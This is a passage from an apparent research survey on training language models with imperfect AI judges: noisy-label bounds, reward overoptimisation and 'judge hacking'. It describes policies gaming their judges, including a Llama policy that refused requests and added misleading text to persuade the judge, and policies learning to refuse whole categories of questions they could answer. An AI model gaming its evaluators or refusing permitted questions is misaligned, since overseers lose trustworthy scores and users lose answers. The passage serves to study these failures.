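The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the label as given, and the second is the loss if the label were reversed. The result, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For a simplified class of policies and data with good coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most order √(d/n) / (1 − 2f), where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters. Keeping the shortfall fixed therefore requires 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels, the same factor as before. The theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice the developer has to tune it on validation data.

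Flipped labels do less harm on some data than on others. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO and two related losses after a limited number of training steps. When the model's internal representations of the two classes of example form tight clusters that are far apart, the model's error in ranking new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate f gets close to one half. When the clusters overlap, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2f)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are.

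Im and Li tested the effect of label errors by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a given trait, with some of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", which had well-separated representations, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", which had poorly separated ones. Accuracy on both fell to chance at a flip rate of 0.5. These statements are much simpler than the long answers a judge usually compares, so the same tolerance for errors may not hold for those answers. Im and Li also cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are wrong. If those errors were random, they would quadruple the number of labels needed.

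### When an error counts as random

Flip rates usually differ from pair to pair, since a judge confuses two good answers more often than it confuses a good answer with gibberish. As long as every rate is below one half, the majority still prefers the same answer in each pair, so uneven flips don't change the Nash policy if there is a Condorcet winner.

If preferences are cyclic, uneven flips change the Nash policy. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and a quarter of the labels comparing A with B are flipped. In the judge's labels, A then beats B only 60% of the time, and the Nash policy for those labels gives A and B 40% each and C 20%. Under the true preferences, A beats that policy 54% of the time. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that models how likely each pair is to be flipped, and proves that it has the same minimiser on flipped data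 as the usual loss has on clean data. The quality of the correction depends on how accurately the flips are modelled.

A language model set to give its most likely verdict repeats any mistake it makes on a pair, so asking it again doesn't help. But its mistakes can still act like random ones across many prompts if they share no pattern the policy could learn. Wilson and colleagues found this for wrong majority votes.

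Many of a judge's errors share a cause. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a preference for one position, and gaps in knowledge. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses removes the position bias, but no similar fix can supply knowledge the judge lacks.

If labels can be wrong in any way, even a small share of bad ones sets a minimum error. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) considers data in which an adversary may have altered a fraction ε of the preferences. A method that trims suspicious labels recovers the parameters of a linear reward to within roughly ε. Collecting more data with the same fraction of bad labels doesn't shrink this error bound to zero, as it does the bound for random flips.

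### How far a biased judge can mislead

Systematic error changes which policy training aims for. Suppose that on every pair of responses, the judge's preference probability differs from the target's by at most e. Let π̂ be the Nash policy for the judge, and let π be any other policy. Then

P_target(π beats π̂) ≤ P_judge(π beats π̂) + e ≤ 1/2 + e.

The first step holds because a win rate is an average over pairs, and the judge's error on each pair is at most e. The second holds because no policy beats π̂ more than half the time under the judge's preferences. The duality gap is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one, so under the target it is at most 2e. If e is 0.05, no policy beats π̂ more than 55% of the time under the target, and the gap is at most 0.1.

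The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If training stops early at a policy whose gap under the judge is δ, that policy's gap under the target is at most δ + 2e. Further rounds can reduce δ but not e.

By the same reasoning, label errors weaken the guarantee for a single round. If the judge prefers the new policy to the old one 53% of the time and e is 0.05, the win rate under the target could be as low as 48%. Early rounds are fairly safe because their gains are large. In later rounds, the measured gains become smaller than the possible error, so the new policy may be worse than the old one under the target even when the judge prefers it.

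No better bound is possible without knowing more about the errors. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and the judge prefers A 50.1% of the time, while the target preference for A is 45.1%. The judge's Nash policy always gives A, but B beats A 54.9% of the time under the target preference. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem fragile consensus, because a tiny error in the estimated preferences can change which response wins.

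Ahmed and colleagues address this by choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of preferences near the judge's. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 51% of the time and the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 56%. Always answering A risks a win rate of 46%. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% raises the worst case to 47.6%, whichever response turns out to be better. They show that the problem is hard to solve exactly, so they optimise a simpler objective that is a lower bound on the worst case. In their summarisation experiments, outside judges preferred the result to the Nash-MD baseline in five of six settings. The guarantee holds for the true preferences only if they lie inside the chosen set, and the developer has to choose the set's size without knowing how biased the judge is.

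The quantity e also differs from the share of labels that are wrong. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the judge picks it every time, the judge always sides with the majority, yet e is 0.3. Under the bound, an opponent could then win 80% of the time, although a judge that gets every majority right still leads to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. The bound is far too pessimistic in such cases. It also assumes that e holds on every pair, which is more than a developer can know.

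### Errors on responses that nobody checked

Developers can't compare the judge with the target on every pair, so they usually check it on a sample, often of responses from the starting model or from other models. Training then moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in that sample. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that theoretical work on selecting among a model's responses also commonly measures a reward model's error on samples from the reference policy and leaves that error in the final bound.

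In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on other models' responses can select the one that is least accurate on the policy's own. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for human preferences, and trained five weaker reward models on its labels. The one trained only on UltraFeedback responses, which other models had written, ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, the best of the five, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, the worst of the five. The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly.

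*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* turns this concern into a bound. It measures two things for each prompt:

- The judge error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's preference probability and the target's, over pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy.
- The universal coverage coefficient C is the largest value that any policy π can give to the average of π(y)/π_ref(y), taken over π's own responses. A policy reaches it by always giving the reference policy's rarest response, so C is one over that response's probability.

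If the reference policy gives 100 responses with equal probability, C is 100. A policy that concentrates on a few of them gives more weight to any errors the judge makes on those responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the judge's average error on pairs from any two policies is at most ε × C. Substituting this for e in the derivation above gives a duality gap of at most 2εC. The paper's method restricts the game to a finite sample of responses, which raises the bound to 3εC, or 5εC when it solves the game by self-play.

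### Two worlds with the same judge

The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. The proof describes two possible worlds in which the judge behaves identically but the right answer differs.

A judge compares 100 equally likely responses. It prefers response 1 to each of the others 65% of the time and considers those 99 tied with one another. In two possible worlds, the target preference differs from the judge's only in the comparison between responses 1 and 2. In world A, the target preference favors response 1 over response 2 95% of the time, so response 1 is the best answer. In world B, it favors response 1 over response 2 only 35% of the time, so response 2 is the best answer.

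Any training method that relies on the judge produces the same policy in both worlds. Let p be the probability that this policy gives response 1. In world A, response 1 beats the policy at least 50% + 15% × (1 − p) of the time. In world B, response 2 beats it 50% + 15% × p of the time. A policy that always gives response 1 is perfect in world A but loses 65% of the time to response 2 in world B. The best compromise is p = 1/2, where one response in each world still beats the policy 57.5% of the time, a duality gap of 0.15.

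In both worlds the judge is wrong by 30 percentage points on one pair out of 4,950 and exactly right on the rest, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.0042. Random sampling would draw that pair about once in 5,000 comparisons, so a developer who tested the judge on a few hundred pairs would probably conclude that it was perfect.

In general, the unavoidable gap in this construction is εC/(2√2). The upper and lower bounds are therefore both proportional to εC, but the upper bound is about 8.5 times larger. For this judge, the upper bound of 3εC is 1.27, which provides no guarantee because it is larger than any possible gap.

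The theorem rules out a guarantee based on average error alone, without a term for coverage. But it applies only when ε is at most √2/(3C), so the gap it proves is never larger than 1/6. A language model's rarest response has a tiny probability, so for language models the theorem covers only judges with almost no error on average. It also doesn't imply that a typical judge errs on the pair that matters most.

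The problem is less severe if a single score for each response determines the target preference. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* cites earlier work showing that the best achievable loss is then proportional to the score error times the square root of a coverage coefficient, and that this coefficient concerns only the policy one wants to match. With general preferences, a method needs information about how a response fares against every possible opponent, including rare ones. But if the real preferences are cyclic, assuming a score to reduce the effect of label errors would itself introduce a systematic error.

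### Biased labels on unknown prompts

A judge may also be reliable on most prompts and biased on a few that the developer can't identify. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, proposes a lower bound for this case, again with two worlds. They differ only in which response is better on a share α of the prompts. On those prompts, a label favours the better response with probability 1/2 + b in one world and 1/2 − b in the other. After n comparisons, according to the theorem, any learner falls short of the best average reward in at least one world by

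(γ/4) × exp( −n × α × κ ), with κ = 4b × artanh(2b).

γ is the reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong world. With α = 5% and b = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.4% of γ after 1,000 comparisons. If something flagged the affected prompts, about 4,600 comparisons would be enough to reduce the loss to 1% of γ.

The loss disappears as labels accumulate, which one would expect from random error but not from bias. This happens because the proof doesn't match the set-up. Suppose that, for some prompt, A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. The labels favour A 60% of the time in the first world and B 40% of the time in the second, so they favour A 60% of the time in both. The labels are therefore the same in both worlds, but the formula assumes that they differ.

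The set-up therefore supports the harsher conclusion that, if the stakes are equal in the two worlds, a learner that sees only labels loses at least half of γ in one of them, however many labels it collects. Flagging the affected prompts wouldn't help unless the learner also knew which way the labels are biased there. The paper is a single-author working draft with placeholders for its figures, so its exact formula shouldn't carry much weight.

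### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can rank every pair correctly and still be ineffective for training a policy. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient methods, the form of reinforcement learning that makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If the judge gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the updates are tiny and the policy hardly changes.

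They measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own responses. By their first theorem, raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to one over the cube root of this variance. Suppose one judge scores three equally likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the responses identically, but the first judge's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so the lower bound on the time is about 12 times as large with that judge. The theorem applies to any reward, including the true one.

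A second theorem, for policies that store a separate probability for each response, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate judge and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate judge in the proof ranks nearly everything else wrongly but gives a high score to one good response, which is enough to make that response common.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with each of the five reward models, with ArmoRM, and with a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but reduced the spread of its scores. Multiplying every score by a constant can raise the variance, so they first put all the reward models on a common scale.

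| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (the simulated target) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

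The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate judges did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The study used only a handful of judges, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is little evidence about judges in general.

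High variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy in a reward model. In a further test of four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the highest true reward, because it was inaccurate. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall. Variance also depends on the policy being trained, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

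Random flips cause a milder version of the same problem. When the score is a win rate, flips at rate f multiply its variance by (1 − 2f)², so training on the labels still moves the model in the right direction, but more weakly. A method that selects responses without using gradients avoids this problem. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for choosing the best of N samples, however close together its scores are.

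### How many gold labels a judge can save

All these bounds depend on the judge's error, and a developer can measure that error only with gold labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that using the judge to reduce the number of gold labels needed yields only a small reduction once the model being evaluated performs as well as the judge.

They first show why a high rate of agreement is not enough. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and two newer models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The first model is 85% accurate and the second is 95% accurate. Scored against the judge's answers, the first gets 95%, because it repeats most of the judge's mistakes, and the second gets 85%, so the worse model ranks higher. Training on that judge's verdicts would likewise penalise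 a model for correcting the judge's mistakes.

If a judge agrees with the gold labels a fraction r of the time, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge can therefore rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 95% agreement, that threshold is ten percentage points, which is larger than the usual gap between leading models.

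A small set of gold labels can correct such a bias, since it shows how far the judge's average verdict is from the truth. Dorner and colleagues bound the precision of the corrected estimate when the judge can give unlimited verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, an unbiased method that draws its gold labels at random can be at most as precise as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many gold labels without the judge. If the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

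For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge correctly labels 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge flags 18% of all answers as wrong, but half of those are right. The squared correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels, ρ², is then 0.39, so an evaluation that would need 1,000 gold labels without the judge still needs about 610 with it.

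In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, the saving was often well below half. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped somewhat, but not enough to raise the saving above half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

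The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four instead of two. The theorem also covers only measuring a model, not training one. A judge that saves few gold labels may still improve a policy, but the developer will need nearly as many gold labels to confirm the improvement as they would without the judge.

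## What happens when a model is trained hard against a fallible judge?

Training a policy against an imperfect judge often improves its responses at first. With more training, the judge's scores keep rising but the responses get worse. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### The rise and fall of true quality

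Measuring this decline with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They used the gold model's labels on 90,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n sampling).

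With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gold reward falls back to its starting value at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

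Larger reward models and more labels both raised the gold reward, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The usual penalty for drift limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

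Simple noise in the scores can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with high scores selects for quality and noise equally, so the gold reward rises half as fast as the score but never falls. A fall requires a different pattern of errors, such as very high scores for a flaw that is rare in ordinary responses.

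DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

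How far a policy can usefully move depends on how many comparisons its reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out this relationship. In their theory, every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

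σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels provide no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so no use of the labels can gain more than that. A policy limited to a divergence of K can also gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

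Once K reaches about log(2pM), increasing it further can't help. Only more labels can, and they help slowly. Even if every response suited every prompt (p = 1), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the divergence they support from 7.6 to 14.5, and the largest possible gain by only 38%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The theory accounts for limited information and random label errors, but not for consistent errors, such as those of a judge that keeps preferring wrong answers.

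### Approval without accuracy

A developer who uses a ready-made language model as the judge may see no early improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the right answer, and estimated the probability that the solution's final answer was correct. The reward was its probability for "Yes", rescaled. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, trained each for at least 150 steps without a penalty for drift, and measured accuracy and the judge's approval on 200 other problems. The table shows some of the pairings and two runs that used an answer key as the reward.

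| Policy | Source of reward | Judge's approval, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Answer key | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
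| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

This is judge hacking, in which the judge's approval rises while gold-label quality stays flat or falls. No pairing of policy and judge gained more than 4 points of accuracy at any check during training, which is about one standard error on 200 problems. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training recipe could improve that policy, but the judges' labels didn't. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points with the answer key, too few to distinguish from zero. Its failure to improve under the judges is therefore not evidence against them, though its collapse under the weakest judges is evidence against those judges.

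Accuracy during training looked more encouraging. The policy's training samples became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, and the 1.5B policy's accuracy under the 3B judge rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. Most of this improvement was sharpening. By step 50, that policy's random samples had gained 23 points on held-out problems, but its greedy answers had gained only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. The same happened at first when the answer key provided the reward, so rising accuracy on training samples is weak evidence of new ability under any reward.

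Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent and ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the result. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers and found that the most common mistake was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127), followed by arithmetic errors (54). In nearly all pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies weren't winning approval by writing longer answers.

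Training can also raise a judge's approval without raising accuracy when the model judges itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers and train on those judgements with DPO. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. With an answer key in place of the judge, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed the gap between approval and accuracy.

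Zhou gives a simple limit on that gap. If the judge accepts a share F of wrong answers and rejects a share R of right ones, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × F − accuracy × R ≤ 1 − accuracy.

A policy with 20% accuracy allows a gap of up to 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Judge hacking can therefore produce the largest gaps on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where good feedback could help most.

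Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to solve the problem as part of its check had done little, because seeing the policy's answer influenced its solution. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. That was rare in this experiment, because a judge with room to reason could solve nearly all the problems that the policy got wrong. The remedy should help less on problems that the judge can't solve.

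### The judge's accuracy or the gap?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this view, the damage depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, so a judge that works well today could fail with a stronger policy. Wang considers the alternative that the damage depends on the judge's own accuracy. Which view is right matters to any developer who plans to train a new model with the previous one as judge.

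To compare the two explanations, Wang measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one. Wang measured the depth of hacking by the share of wrong answers the judge accepted late in training, rescaled so that 0 means no change from the start and 100% means it accepted all of them. Across the 12 pairings, more accurate judges were hacked less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation between depth and the gap was only −0.30, and its margin of error included zero.

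One comparison, chosen in advance, contradicts the gap explanation. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, so if the explanation were right, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, it reached a depth of one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and later levelled off at 82%, compared with 41%. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result.

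Twelve pairings still can't settle the dispute. For a given policy, a more accurate judge also has a larger lead, so accuracy and lead are hard to separate with only two policies. The difference between their correlations with depth could be anywhere from −0.95 to zero, and even that range is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

The experiment also barely tests the case the gap explanation is about, a judge weaker than its policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was not clearly weaker, since it came from a newer generation of models and solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. By the lower of two thresholds, training fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled one of the policy's own size. Kenton and colleagues did use a weaker judge, with a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Under their plain AI-feedback baseline, the judge's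 approval rose while the policy's accuracy fell, and hacking came faster when they weakened the judge further. But a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy, so this result fits either explanation.

A judge's size alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists being fooled. Within each of three model families, the larger judge was fooled less, but judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up at 37%, 67% and 85%, depending on the family.

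### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether a judge improves when it reasons before giving a score, using general instructions that have no answer key. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the trusted judge and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some giving a score directly and others reasoning first. They then used each small judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

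Most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a penalty for drift nor rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction prevented it.

When policies were trained against judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the researchers' chosen measure of success, rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers inspected 100 or more outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it consistently refused requests and added misleading text that convinced the judge that refusing was right. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this trick,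 but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on a newer version of Arena-Hard, a standard test. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 86.2% on the hard technical questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. The two Qwen policies did not reach such scores, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

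Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses did not predict any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement before policy training | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
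| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. A likely reason is that training produced responses unlike any in the fixed set. The judges with copied reasoning seem to have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that fooled the small judge could fool the large one too.

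Gao and colleagues could define a reward model's scores as the truth because they were studying how a proxy departs from its target. When the gold model is meant to stand in for people, a high score from it can be another sign of judge hacking. In this experiment, only reading the outputs revealed the hacking.

### What carries over to new questions

A judge's errors during training matter little if they affect only the training questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 runs with policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to test which errors carry over to other questions. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward only if the policy was right more than half the time.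 Each run used 750 training questions, 120 steps and a penalty for drift.

Policies trained on verdicts about single answers learned to exploit their judges, but this hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a judge that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded about 84% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the judge rewarded on each training question.

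Correct verdicts did not carry over to new questions much better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the answers agreed least. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points higher. The better judges' knowledge led to about one more correct answer per hundred new questions. Training mainly taught the policy to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32 samples and a vote.

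A judge's low confidence in a whole category did carry over to the policies trained against it. At the usual probability threshold of 0.5, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35% of answers. For the Qwen judge, an answer then needed a probability above 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had given a probability of 0.96.

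Among the training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The Llama policy could answer 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to answer 98% of questions about 187 other capitals of former states that it could previously name, but only 1% of questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

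Strictness explains part of this loss. When Yue and Vance rejected right answers at random until the policy abstained equally often, Llama still refused about half of the questions about former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, they copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only those 12 by hand. Llama refused 31% of the former-capital questions when the copy accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12. With a copy of a more lenient judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

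One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states. The judge was harsher on one category, and the policy learned a rule to refuse that category. A network can detect from a question whether it concerns a former state, so it can apply the rule to questions it has never seen.

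This also explains why errors did carry over in the mathematics experiments. A wrong trivia answer that the judge accepts applies only to that question, but a model can reuse a fluent, confident style of solution on any problem. Yue and Vance found that training with a judge that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

### Why juries and averages missed the loss

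Adding judges helps correct one judge's mistakes only if the others make different ones. In Yue and Vance's experiments with judges from different developers, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge, but at the strict setting it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former capitals. The policies trained on this vote refused 85% and 95% of the other former capitals they had known.

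Juries also failed in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong answers. Zhou required judges from three model families to approve an answer unanimously. This jury accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before self-training and 55% afterwards, even though two of the judges had played no part in training. In all, the judges unanimously approved 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they had erred independently. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's high error rate, and a smaller part from their tendency to accept the same wrong answers.

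Accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the lost category for a different reason. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained as often because of random rejections. The judges had changed which questions the policy refused but not how many, so the totals looked normal. A developer can find such a loss only by breaking the refusals down by kind of question. Yue and Vance also suggest checking before training, by scoring the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and looking for kinds of question on which the judge rejects most of them.

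The loss extended beyond questions about former capitals. In a test on 2,569 new questions, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that they had reliably answered before. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### The model's own vote as the judge

If a judge's knowledge hardly carries over to new questions, a policy might do nearly as well without one. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key for that question; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. These labels stayed fixed throughout training, unlike the majority votes that Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse.

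This vote scored only 0.2 points below the real answer key, averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset. That average somewhat understates the gap, because the answer key for one of the three datasets was poor. It compared text with a short list of accepted answers and rejected 37–39% of correct answers. Without that dataset, the vote scored 1.2 points below the key on average. Under the vote, the trained policies refused 9% and 11% of the former capitals, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge.

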